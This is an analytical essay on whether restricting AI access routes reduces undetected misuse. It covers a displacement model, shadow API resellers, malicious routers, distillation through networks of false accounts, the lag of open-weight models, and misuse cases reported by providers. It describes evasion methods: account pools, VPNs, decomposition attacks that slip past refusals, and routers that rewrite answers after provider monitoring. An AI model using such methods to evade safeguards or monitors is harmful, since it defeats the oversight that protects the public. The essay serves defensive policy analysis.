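Restricting an access route changes who uses it as well as what the provider can see on it. Some misusers give up, and some stay and face better monitoring. The rest move elsewhere, as spammers do when a hosting company drops them. If enough of them move, the provider's recall can rise while more misuse goes undetected overall.

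### How much displacement a restriction can bear

Suppose people misuse a model M times a month over one route, and the provider detects a share r₀ of this misuse. It misses (1 − r₀)M. The provider then restricts the route. A share q of the misuse stops, a share d moves to a place where nobody detects it, and the provider detects the rest at a new rate, r₁. The undetected misuse is now

[(1 − r₁)(1 − d − q) + d] × M

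so the restriction reduces undetected misuse only if

(1 − r₁)(1 − d − q) + d < 1 − r₀

Take r₀ = 0.4, r₁ = 0.7 and q = 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured q or d for an AI provider. Before the restriction, 0.60M goes undetected. If 30% of the misuse moves out of sight, the figure falls to 0.48M. If half of it moves, the figure rises to 0.62M, even though monitoring on the route has become much better. Solving for d gives the break-even point:

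d* = [r₁ − r₀ + q(1 − r₁)] / r₁

With these numbers, d* is about 0.47.

The provider's own statistics would look good on either side of that point. At d = 0.5, its recall rises from 40% to 70%. It also catches less misuse, 0.28M instead of 0.40M, and could easily take this as a sign that misuse is falling.

The break-even point is much lower when the restriction barely improves recall. This is likely for rules about which harness a subscriber may use, because the provider already has the prompts, the answers and the account. If recall stays at 0.4, the restriction does harm once 15% of the misuse moves to where the provider can't see it.

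Displaced misuse is not always invisible, however. Someone who moves to a reseller may still reach the same provider's servers under another account, and someone who switches from GPT to Claude comes under Anthropic's monitoring. Write r₂ for the share of displaced misuse that somebody detects. The last d in the inequality becomes (1 − r₂)d, and r₁ − r₂ replaces r₁ at the bottom of the break-even formula. With r₀ = 0.4 and q = 0.1 as before, the break-even points are:

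| Recall after the restriction (r₁) | Nobody detects displaced misuse (r₂ = 0) | Somebody detects a fifth of it (r₂ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 47% | 66% |

If r₂ is at least as high as r₀, and recall on the route has not fallen, displacement cannot make monitoring worse. Anthropic's January block on OpenCode came close to this case for users who switched to an API key, because Anthropic could still check their prompts.

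The formula gives every act of misuse the same weight, regardless of how harmful it is. A misuser who has to use a weaker model may do less damage, which would reduce the effect of displacement just as a higher r₂ would. The formula also holds M fixed, although moving to a criminal reseller can create new misuse.

Huxiu expects a high d for OpenAI's approval rule. It argues that if OpenAI wiped out the routers, their customers would switch models rather than go back to OpenAI's website and pay. Switching would be very easy because the same routers already sell Claude, Gemini and Chinese models. This is an opinion about ordinary customers, but a fraudster on the same router could switch to the same models. Anthropic and Google can monitor the people who pick their models, so unauthorised resellers and open-weight models are the more worrying destinations.

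### The market in unauthorised access

Huxiu found sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, offering a month of unlimited use for 44.9 yuan (about six dollars). The sellers can charge so little because they draw on pools of accounts.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on securing routers, describes how a router uses a pool of provider accounts. The customer sends a request with a key that the router issued. The router picks an account from the pool, attaches that account's credentials, forwards the request to the provider and returns the answer. It can spread requests across the pool and switch accounts when one fails. Legitimate routers can work this way too, with accounts they are entitled to use.

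A pool of accounts mixes up the records that monitoring relies on, because one customer's requests are spread across several accounts and each account contains requests from several customers. A detector like Isak and Dressman's, which adds up everything one user has obtained, would combine the requests of unrelated customers. Safety identifiers would solve this, but a reseller hiding from the provider has no reason to send them.

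*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about these services. The paper counts a service as a shadow API if it sells access to proprietary models in regions the provider does not serve, uses its own credentials and does not document where its access comes from. This definition excludes OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure.

To find shadow APIs, the researchers started with papers accepted in 2024 by two large conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of the 2,113 papers with public code, 92 used a language-model API, and 21 of those called at least one shadow API. The researchers searched GitHub for the addresses of these shadow APIs, then searched again for any new addresses in the projects they found, until no more turned up. They ended with 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals. Most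 of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where access to some of the models is restricted.

In that starting sample, 21 of the 92 API-using projects, almost a quarter, went through an unauthorised reseller. This is the nearest thing to a measurement of displacement. The share was presumably higher among researchers in blocked regions, since those who could buy access directly had less reason to take the risk. Most of the reseller users were doing ordinary research, but they show that a regional ban does not keep determined users away, and that a provider may then know less about them than if it had sold them an account.

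A provider would also find it hard to get help from these resellers, because the operator of a shadow API may be untraceable or gone. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing. An approved router, by contrast, has staff who can look up a customer.

### What the shadow APIs delivered

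Zhang and colleagues chose three of the services, labelled A, E and H, for in-depth testing because of their popularity, accessibility and range of models. They requested eight OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models through each service, giving 24 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model as sold by one service. They identified the model behind each endpoint with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a model a set of chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models.

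Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one on sale. Three more matched the right model, but their answers were unusually far from the official ones. When the researchers tested the matching tool on endpoints they had set up with known models, it was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged an endpoint that served the advertised model 3% of the time.

Even when the model doesn't match the one advertised, the prompt may still have gone to the right company. Eighteen of the endpoints were advertised as serving OpenAI or Google models, and 15 of these matched a model from the right company, sometimes in a different version. One service sold GPT-5-mini and appeared to deliver GPT-5. If the fingerprints are right, most prompts sent through these services still reached OpenAI's or Google's servers, where the provider's classifiers could check them one at a time.

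The other three endpoints, all sold as OpenAI models, matched small open-weight models from Chinese developers. Requests to these endpoints would never have reached OpenAI. The evidence is weak for two of them, which fingerprinting identified as GLM-4-9B, a model with nine billion parameters. They scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a mathematics competition test. The researchers point out that a model that small should have done far worse, so a different model may have been answering.

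Resellers did not consistently weaken the models' refusals. The researchers sent harmful requests disguised by known jailbreak methods and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. With one method, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 from Google and about 0.67 from resellers. With another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 from OpenAI and 0.04 from service A. A low score may mean only that the answer was useless, since the resold Gemini 2.5 Flash also got only about 37% of medical exam questions right, against 84% for the official version. Misusers are probably drawn to shadow APIs by the price and anonymity rather than by a more compliant model.

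The audit covers September to December 2025, before the restrictions of 2026, and Zhang and colleagues do not extend its results to the 14 services they did not test. They found the services through academic code, whereas criminals may prefer other resellers, which could be worse.

### Resellers that attack their own customers

Some resellers misuse the traffic that passes through them. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, bought access to 28 paid routers from shops on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. A router can change answers as well as read them, because no provider signs its answers in a way the customer's software can check. If the customer is running an agent, a changed answer can make the agent run an altered command on the customer's computer.

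Of the 428 routers tested, nine (about 2%) injected malicious code into the answers; one was paid and eight were free. Seventeen (about 4%) touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one router took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key they had exposed. The true rates could be higher, since two routers attacked only when certain conditions were met, and a more careful attacker could have waited until the test ended.

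Routers run without malicious intent can still create security risks if they rely on leaked keys or pass traffic to a compromised relay. Liu and colleagues leaked an OpenAI key, which was then used to generate 100 million tokens. They also set up poorly secured decoys, which handled two billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 sessions, the agent was already set to act without asking for approval.

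Displacement can increase M through stolen credentials. An honest programmer who loses legitimate access and turns to a cheap reseller may also lose cloud passwords and API keys. Those keys can go into the account pools, and someone else can then misuse a model under the programmer's name.

A malicious router also defeats the provider's monitoring. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites work showing that an intermediary can rewrite a harmless answer after the model produces it and before the agent acts on it. The provider's log then contains the harmless version, so no classifier or telemetry rule at the provider would find the attack.

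These findings support checking intermediaries before they connect, as OpenAI now does. But a seller who uses stolen accounts is unlikely to apply for approval. The rule mostly affects companies willing to be identified, and OpenAI has to find the others by looking for their accounts. The rule could help indirectly if approved routers are cheap and easy enough to attract customers away from the criminal ones. If approval is slow or only large companies get it, honest customers may move to the criminal routers instead.

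### Distillation through networks of false accounts

The best-documented attempts to get around a restriction come from rival AI companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using Claude's answers to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
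|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Because Anthropic would not sell to them, the three went through commercial resellers. The resellers spread the traffic across Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms, and opened a new account whenever Anthropic banned one. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

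The regional ban may have made monitoring harder mainly by sending unrelated customers to resellers. Many of them presumably used a reseller because they could not buy from Anthropic, and their ordinary requests made the distillers' requests harder to spot. The ban may have had less effect on the distillers themselves. If DeepSeek had been able to buy Claude, it might have used an account in its own name, and Anthropic would have known whose prompts it was reading. But Anthropic's terms forbid distillation by any customer, so a laboratory that planned it would have had a reason to hide even if Anthropic had sold to China.

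The opposite reading is that the disguise failed, because Anthropic attributed each campaign to a particular company with high confidence. It relied on IP addresses, request metadata, technical traces of the accounts' infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised requests. The metadata of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. None of this evidence depended on controlling which program the user ran.

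Both readings have some merit, and the evidence cannot establish how large r₂ is, because Anthropic can report only the campaigns it found. Distillation is also unusually easy to detect because it needs huge numbers of answers. These campaigns averaged nearly 700 exchanges per account, and Anthropic describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same skill. A fraudster who needs 30 answers produces no such pattern and could go unnoticed among the network's unrelated customers. So r₂ may be high for distillation and low for small-scale crime, even on the same accounts.

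MiniMax's campaign continued after Anthropic detected it. Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was watching the campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new model.

Anthropic responded with better classifiers, tools for spotting coordinated accounts, and information sharing with other laboratories and cloud companies. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it called the pathways most often exploited for false accounts. These are weaknesses in how Anthropic gave out accounts, and the list does not include third-party harnesses.

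OpenAI reported similar trouble in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026), saying that a group had been manipulating its models since early July to extract the internal reasoning that OpenAI withholds from users. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this link.

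By November, OpenAI was banning whole networks of linked accounts, thousands or even tens of thousands in a week, as the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan reported in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). OpenAI said it aimed to leave distillers with less material and make it slower and more expensive to get. This aim is realistic, since banned users keep coming back, and it suggests that the number of bans is a poor measure of success. A rising count could mean that OpenAI is finding a larger share of the false accounts or that resellers are opening more of them.

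Xinzhiyuan also described an OpenAI experiment that trained copies of one base model on a stronger model's outputs. Copies trained on the stronger model's full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than copies trained on its final answers and summarised reasoning. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes distillation less useful, and OpenAI can do this on every access route without excluding anyone.

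### How far behind the open-weight models are

Distillation matters for displacement because it may improve the models that displaced users can turn to. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run it privately. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, so nobody can impose them on every copy. For someone who runs a copy on their own machines, r₂ is essentially zero. A restriction can still force this person to use a less capable model, and how much less capable depends on the lag between open-weight and closed models.

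*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on a general index of test scores. For each open-weight model, it counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, but the leading model's lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

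Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably better reflect what a new user would experience.

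Of the abilities that matter to misusers, hacking is the one researchers have measured best. AISI reported in July that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months before it. In longer simulated attacks on a network, it was nearly seven months behind. AISI had earlier found a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October) estimated that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind.

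| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
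| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The latest result is similar. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's model matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. Its weights became public in November, about five months later. The model did this even though, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot had measured its ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Exploit writing is only part of an attack on a network, so the reduction may have worked and still left the model useful to an attacker.

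It is less clear whether the campaign against distillation has slowed the open-weight developers. Chinese companies released no major flagship models for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences, and some commentators took this as proof that they had depended on distillation. She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, took the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro as the most direct counterexample. Moonshot attributes the gains of the earlier Kimi K3 to its own architectural innovations. Neither side has much evidence, since two months is an ordinary gap between flagship models and Moonshot could have trained Kimi K3.1 Pro partly on answers it collected before the defences improved. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64, so Moonshot, at least, did not fall further behind.

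### How long a restriction can matter

Suppose a closed model is the first that can carry out a certain kind of attack, and open-weight models are six months behind. For those six months, restricting the closed model can prevent some people from carrying out the attack or make them easier to catch. After that, a misuser can download an open-weight model capable of the same attack and run it without monitoring. The closed models will have improved by then, so the restriction still helps against attacks that only the newest models can carry out, but its protection against any particular attack is temporary.

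AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. On this view, a restriction is useful if it stops attackers from getting the same abilities early, but counterproductive if it also keeps defenders out.

The lag gives little protection against misuse that does not need a frontier model. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that an open-weight model could write working exploits at modest cost. Scam messages are surely easier to write. For such tasks, a misuser loses almost nothing by leaving a restricted route. In the first example above, the restriction would do more harm than good if more than 47% of the misusers left.

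On harder tasks, however, attackers may lose capability by switching models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that in a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at developing exploits for the Chrome browser, although its safeguards did not block the work. If having to use such a model halved the harm displaced attackers did, the restriction in the example would reduce undetected harm no matter how many attackers moved.

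Some restricted users will look for a way back to the better model rather than accept a weaker one. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had capable models of their own and still wanted Claude's answers. The researchers in Zhang and colleagues' sample also paid resellers for GPT and Gemini, though free models were available. So Huxiu is probably too quick to assume that users lose nothing by switching. The lag in open-weight models that makes a restriction worthwhile also creates demand for resellers, and a person who needs the newest model is more likely to use an account pool than to download an older model.

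Price is unlikely to hold back the others. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Hardware is a bigger obstacle to running a model privately. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier, which is far too many for a home computer. Most people who switch to a model of that size will probably rent it from a hosting company, which could monitor their requests much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. But a company can host published weights without monitoring requests, and a misuser can choose one that keeps no logs.

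## What reported misuse cases show about the route used

Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on misusers they have caught and banned. These reports are the best public evidence of the routes misusers take, but the companies write far more about what the misusers tried to do than about which program they ran or how the company detected them.

### The routes in 39 cases

The longest report is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. It describes 36 cases, not counting the distillation campaigns and a gang that sold fake access to Claude. OpenAI publishes shorter reports more often. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese propaganda campaigns, and its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam network in Cambodia. The three reports describe 39 cases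 in total.

A case appears under the provider's own app in the table below only if the company names ChatGPT, Claude Code or another of its own programs. A case counts as found by the provider only if the company credits its own classifiers, detection systems or investigations. A phrase such as "we identified" is not enough, because a company could also write that after a tip.

| Route | Cases | Found by the provider | Outside tip | Source of discovery not stated |
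|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| API, with stolen keys for at least part of the time | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| API, through the misuser's own script | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reseller or relay | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Outside agent platform | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Not stated | 20 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Total | 39 | 12 | 3 | 24 |

Anthropic does not give the route in 20 of its cases. Most of these probably involved ordinary accounts on its own apps, since Anthropic tends to mention the route when it was unusual, such as a stolen key. For instance, it calls a consultant who built a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service a "subscriber" but does not name the program the consultant used. The true share of misuse cases on official apps is therefore probably higher than 10 in 39.

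OpenAI's later cases also involved its own app. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes Russian operators who logged in to ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a second Russian group did the same.

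Of the 12 cases that Anthropic found itself, it credits one to a classifier, two to "internal detections" and nine to its investigations. It rarely explains what started an investigation, which could have been a classifier's flag, a news story or an investigator's hunch. The three tips came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group; OpenAI, which alerted Anthropic; and WhatsApp, which alerted OpenAI. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists its sources of leads as detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources, but not the share from each.

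Providers credit their own work in four of the ten cases on official apps and in four of the nine on other known routes. If controlling the client program made misuse much easier to find, providers might find a larger share of the cases on their own apps than on other routes. These figures don't support that claim, but they are weak evidence because there are so few cases and the source is unknown in so many.

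### Misuse inside the official clients

The best-known case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A suspected state-sponsored group had Claude carry out attacks autonomously, reportedly through Claude Code. If so, a ban on outside harnesses would not have stopped it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that every class of attacker it investigated had since adopted the same approach. Attackers do not need Claude Code, because anyone can now download an attack framework such as PentAGI that provides many of the same functions.

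Anthropic's clearest account of misuse through Claude Code concerns a group in northern Yemen that was developing guided weapons. The group had three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. It used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write guidance software. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code.

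The group hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the aim. Claude's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group eventually test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic found the group during an investigation into suspected weapons development and banned its accounts. By then the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

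In this case the requests came through Anthropic's own client, and Anthropic could read the text and ban the accounts. It still let some requests through because it did not recognise their purpose. An outside harness would presumably have sent the same prompts.

Other misusers on official apps evaded the safeguards in the same way. An Iranian developer of surveillance malware used free Claude.ai accounts registered to 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but refused less consistently when the developer broke the work into small web-development tasks. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested were slow to catch this kind of decomposition attack.

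Ordinary work can also hide misuse. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team of Russian freelancers who were using Claude Code to build software for a swarm of attack drones. The team used eight of the accounts only for ordinary freelance work. It reached Claude from Russia by routing its traffic through rented servers, so the official client did not enforce the regional ban either.

### Misuse through stolen keys and resellers

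In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, news media, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist wrote a scanner that searched public software packages for API keys companies had left in them by mistake. A second program spread the hacktivist's requests across the working keys so that the requests blended in with the key owners' traffic.

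The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. At least 14 of the 42 organisations that the hacktivist tracked suffered break-ins. One of them, a platform for managing political campaigns, lost about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined stolen data like this with older leaks in a dark web search engine, where anyone could search by name for people connected to the targeted movement.

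A rule about harnesses would not have stopped this campaign, because outside programs are allowed to use API keys, and an identity check would not have stopped it either, because the keys belonged to legitimate customers. Anthropic does not explain how it found the hacktivist. In another case, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. Detection on this route therefore seems slow, but Anthropic does not give comparable times for misuse on its own apps.

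A third set of criminals obtained keys by tricking an AI company's automated testing system into revealing them, then tried similar methods on about thirty other AI companies in four days. This is a reasonable argument for vetting intermediaries, because a provider that checks how an intermediary stores its keys may prevent thefts, even if the check doesn't help detect misuse.

Resellers also supplied Claude access to a dating fraud run by a Chinese app studio. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 invented people, and at least 25,000 real people took part in the conversations. The studio advertised its apps as fully human. It also used real workers, roughly one for every three AI personas, to make video calls and calm suspicious customers.

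Anthropic could not detect the fraud from any single exchange, because the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app. The accounts were easier to spot than the content because most belonged to Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic says its systems for detecting account abuse often disrupt such accounts. If the studio had been based in a supported country and had bought access openly, its traffic might have seemed entirely normal. The suspicious route was useful evidence in this case, and Anthropic could use it without controlling the studio's software.

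### The biological research accounts

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases of biological research that could have helped someone develop a weapon. Anthropic does not claim the scientists meant harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would change the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Similar research could help scientists develop vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians who planned to do the work at a military institute.

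Anthropic's investigators found that the request would normally have gone through a platform that served dozens of researchers in regions where Anthropic does not sell. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform could send it to a competitor's model. The platform's developers also used Claude for their own work, through resellers and false accounts without zero retention, which is presumably how Anthropic learned so much about the platform.

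Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform on consumer subscriptions under new identities. The researchers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. Blocking the resellers therefore moved some of the use onto Anthropic's own subscriptions.

This case is probably the strongest evidence in the reports for controlling intermediaries. Partners with zero retention were passing on requests from people Anthropic had barred, and an approval rule could require such partners to know their customers. But a classifier that reads the text of requests provided the first clue, and the subscriptions under new identities show that Anthropic's own customer checks were weak too.

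In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks planning work on adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest. Anthropic believes Claude's help was mainly clerical. Restricting what each model would do reduced the harm, even though the regional ban had failed.

The third case involved a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer took about an hour to write a complete grant application with Opus 5 on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. In the last two cases, which concerned venoms and toxins, the classifiers allowed most of the work by design, because they target known weapons and this research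 might have led to medicines.

Anthropic concluded that classifiers alone cannot separate good from bad uses of such research. It wants "account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy", along with retained data. It does not mention needing to control the client program.

### What the companies could not see

Most of what the companies missed happened outside their own services. Anthropic can see what a propagandist writes with Claude, but not what happens to the material after it is published. It could not identify all the channels that carried fake news from a Bangladeshi operator who ran 29 Claude accounts. OpenAI does not know how much money the Cambodian network stole. An official client would not have provided either piece of information, because the publishing and the payments took place on other companies' services.

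A provider may also see only a small part of an operation. According to Bot Mutiny, the Russians whom OpenAI banned in October 2026 mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign content. They had recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the operation's fake research centre published appeared to be those people's own work.

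People who misuse AI often split their work between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian operation that had ChatGPT write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. The dating studio also used other companies' models to edit photos and suggest replies for its human workers. Mali's surveillance platform runs on local models, so banning the consultant did not shut it down.

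Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing information. OpenAI told Anthropic about an operator who had returned to its platform after a ban, and Anthropic used the tip to find a person who was mass-producing political posts in Kenya. Meta took down related Facebook and Instagram activity after OpenAI shared what it knew about the Russian campaign of August 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) linked a ChatGPT account to security firms' reports of hacking, partly through an email address that someone had reportedly used both to open the account and to send phishing messages. None of these leads required the provider to control which program the misuser ran.

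Data about accounts and connections helps in investigations. Anthropic used "account telemetry", together with public sources, to link one propaganda account to an Iranian official. Anthropic does not explain the term, which may mean login records rather than data from a client program. Neither company says that telemetry from its client program first exposed the misuse in any of the 39 cases. Such telemetry could have helped without being mentioned, since companies have good reason not to reveal exactly how they catch people.

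### Why the cases cannot give a rate

A case has to pass through two filters before the public hears of it. The company must detect it and then choose to publish it. If N is the number of misuse cases on a route, r is the company's recall there and p is the share of detected cases that it publishes, then

published cases = N × r × p

The nine cases on known routes other than the provider's own apps could therefore result from very different detection rates. Suppose companies publish a tenth of the cases they detect, so nine published cases means 90 detected. Those 90 could come from 180 actual cases if companies detect half of the misuse on these routes, or from 900 if they detect a tenth. If companies detect half of the misuse on their own apps, their detection rate on the other routes would be the same with 180 cases and one-fifth as high with 900.

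Anthropic publishes only a small selection of the misuse it detects. It analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but its September report describes only five cyber operations. Anthropic says the report's cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. This selection probably overrepresents spies and elaborate schemes relative to petty fraudsters. Anthropic (2025) said earlier that its case studies probably reflected consistent patterns. That may be true of the misusers' methods, but it doesn't show how common each route is.

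The selection of cases could also distort the comparison between routes. Investigators can reconstruct a campaign more fully when they have months of stored text, so customers with zero retention are less likely to appear in a detailed case study. A reseller that hides its customers well may never appear. But companies might publish cases involving stolen keys and reseller networks more often because these make interesting stories.

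None of the 39 descriptions mentions a harness such as OpenCode running on a Claude subscription, which Anthropic blocked in January 2026. Perhaps misusers seldom worked this way, or Anthropic could not detect those who did. The September report also mostly covers the period after the block. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing how many subscribers it banned for misuse before January, with separate figures for Claude Code and outside harnesses.

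In a more systematic search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most of them were ordinary civilian science, so a link to such an institution is a poor sign of weapons work on its own. But the search could not include researchers whose institutions Anthropic had not identified, and Anthropic does not say which routes the projects used.

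## What happened to abuse when social platforms closed their interfaces

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published misuse rates from before and after restricting access. Social platforms restricted their programming interfaces years earlier, sometimes partly to stop abuse, and outside researchers measured some of what followed. Their results are evidence on whether closing an interface reduces abuse and whether it makes the remaining abuse easier to detect.

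A social platform's API lets outside programs read posts and profiles in bulk and, with a user's permission, post, like or follow on the user's behalf. Bulk reading makes personal data easy to harvest, and automated posting makes it easy to spread spam or propaganda through fake accounts. Researchers, journalists and volunteer moderators used the same APIs to find such abuse.

### Facebook before and after Cambridge Analytica

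Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, got its Facebook data from a personality quiz app. The app collected information about the people who took the quiz and about their friends, who had not agreed to it. When the scandal broke in March 2018, the Guardian put the number of harvested profiles at 50 million.

By then Facebook had already closed the part of its API that the app used. It announced in 2014 that apps would lose access to data about a user's friends, and applied the limit to existing apps in 2015. The limit surely reduced harvesting, because an app can't collect profiles that the API no longer returns. But nobody seems to have measured by how much, and the limit came too late for people whose data had already left Facebook. It also did little to help Facebook detect misuse, since the company learned from a Guardian article in December 2015 where the data had gone.

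After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook cut apps' access to groups, events and other features. It also reviewed apps that could collect large amounts of data under the old rules, and had suspended hundreds by August 2018 and tens of thousands by September 2019. It suspended many of them because their developers did not answer its questions, so these figures don't measure how many apps misused data. Still, the power to cut off an app probably made other developers more willing to answer.

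Apps could still misuse the data they were allowed to collect. *CanaryTrap* (2020) shared email addresses with 1,024 Facebook apps as bait and watched for anyone else using them. It found several cases of misuse, including spam and targeted advertising. The study worked from outside the company, using ordinary accounts and a public tool that shows users which advertisers have their details.

The best evidence that a restriction reduced abuse comes from Facebook's efforts to stop fake likes. According to the thesis *A measurement-driven approach towards understanding and detecting abuse of third-party apps*, attackers had used legitimate apps to generate hundreds of millions of fake likes without getting caught. *Measuring and Mitigating OAuth Access Token Abuse by Collusion Networks* explains how. When a user connects an app to Facebook, the app receives an access token, a code that lets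 it act for that user. Some popular apps had weak security settings that exposed these tokens. Websites known as collusion networks offered people free likes in return for their tokens, then used each member's token to like other members' posts.

Facebook could not shut down the apps because they had millions of honest users, so it tested narrower measures with the researchers. Allowing fewer actions per token had little effect, because the networks had so many tokens that they did not need to use any one heavily. Cancelling tokens that the researchers had identified disrupted the networks until they collected new ones. Limits based on the internet addresses and hosting networks behind the requests worked best.

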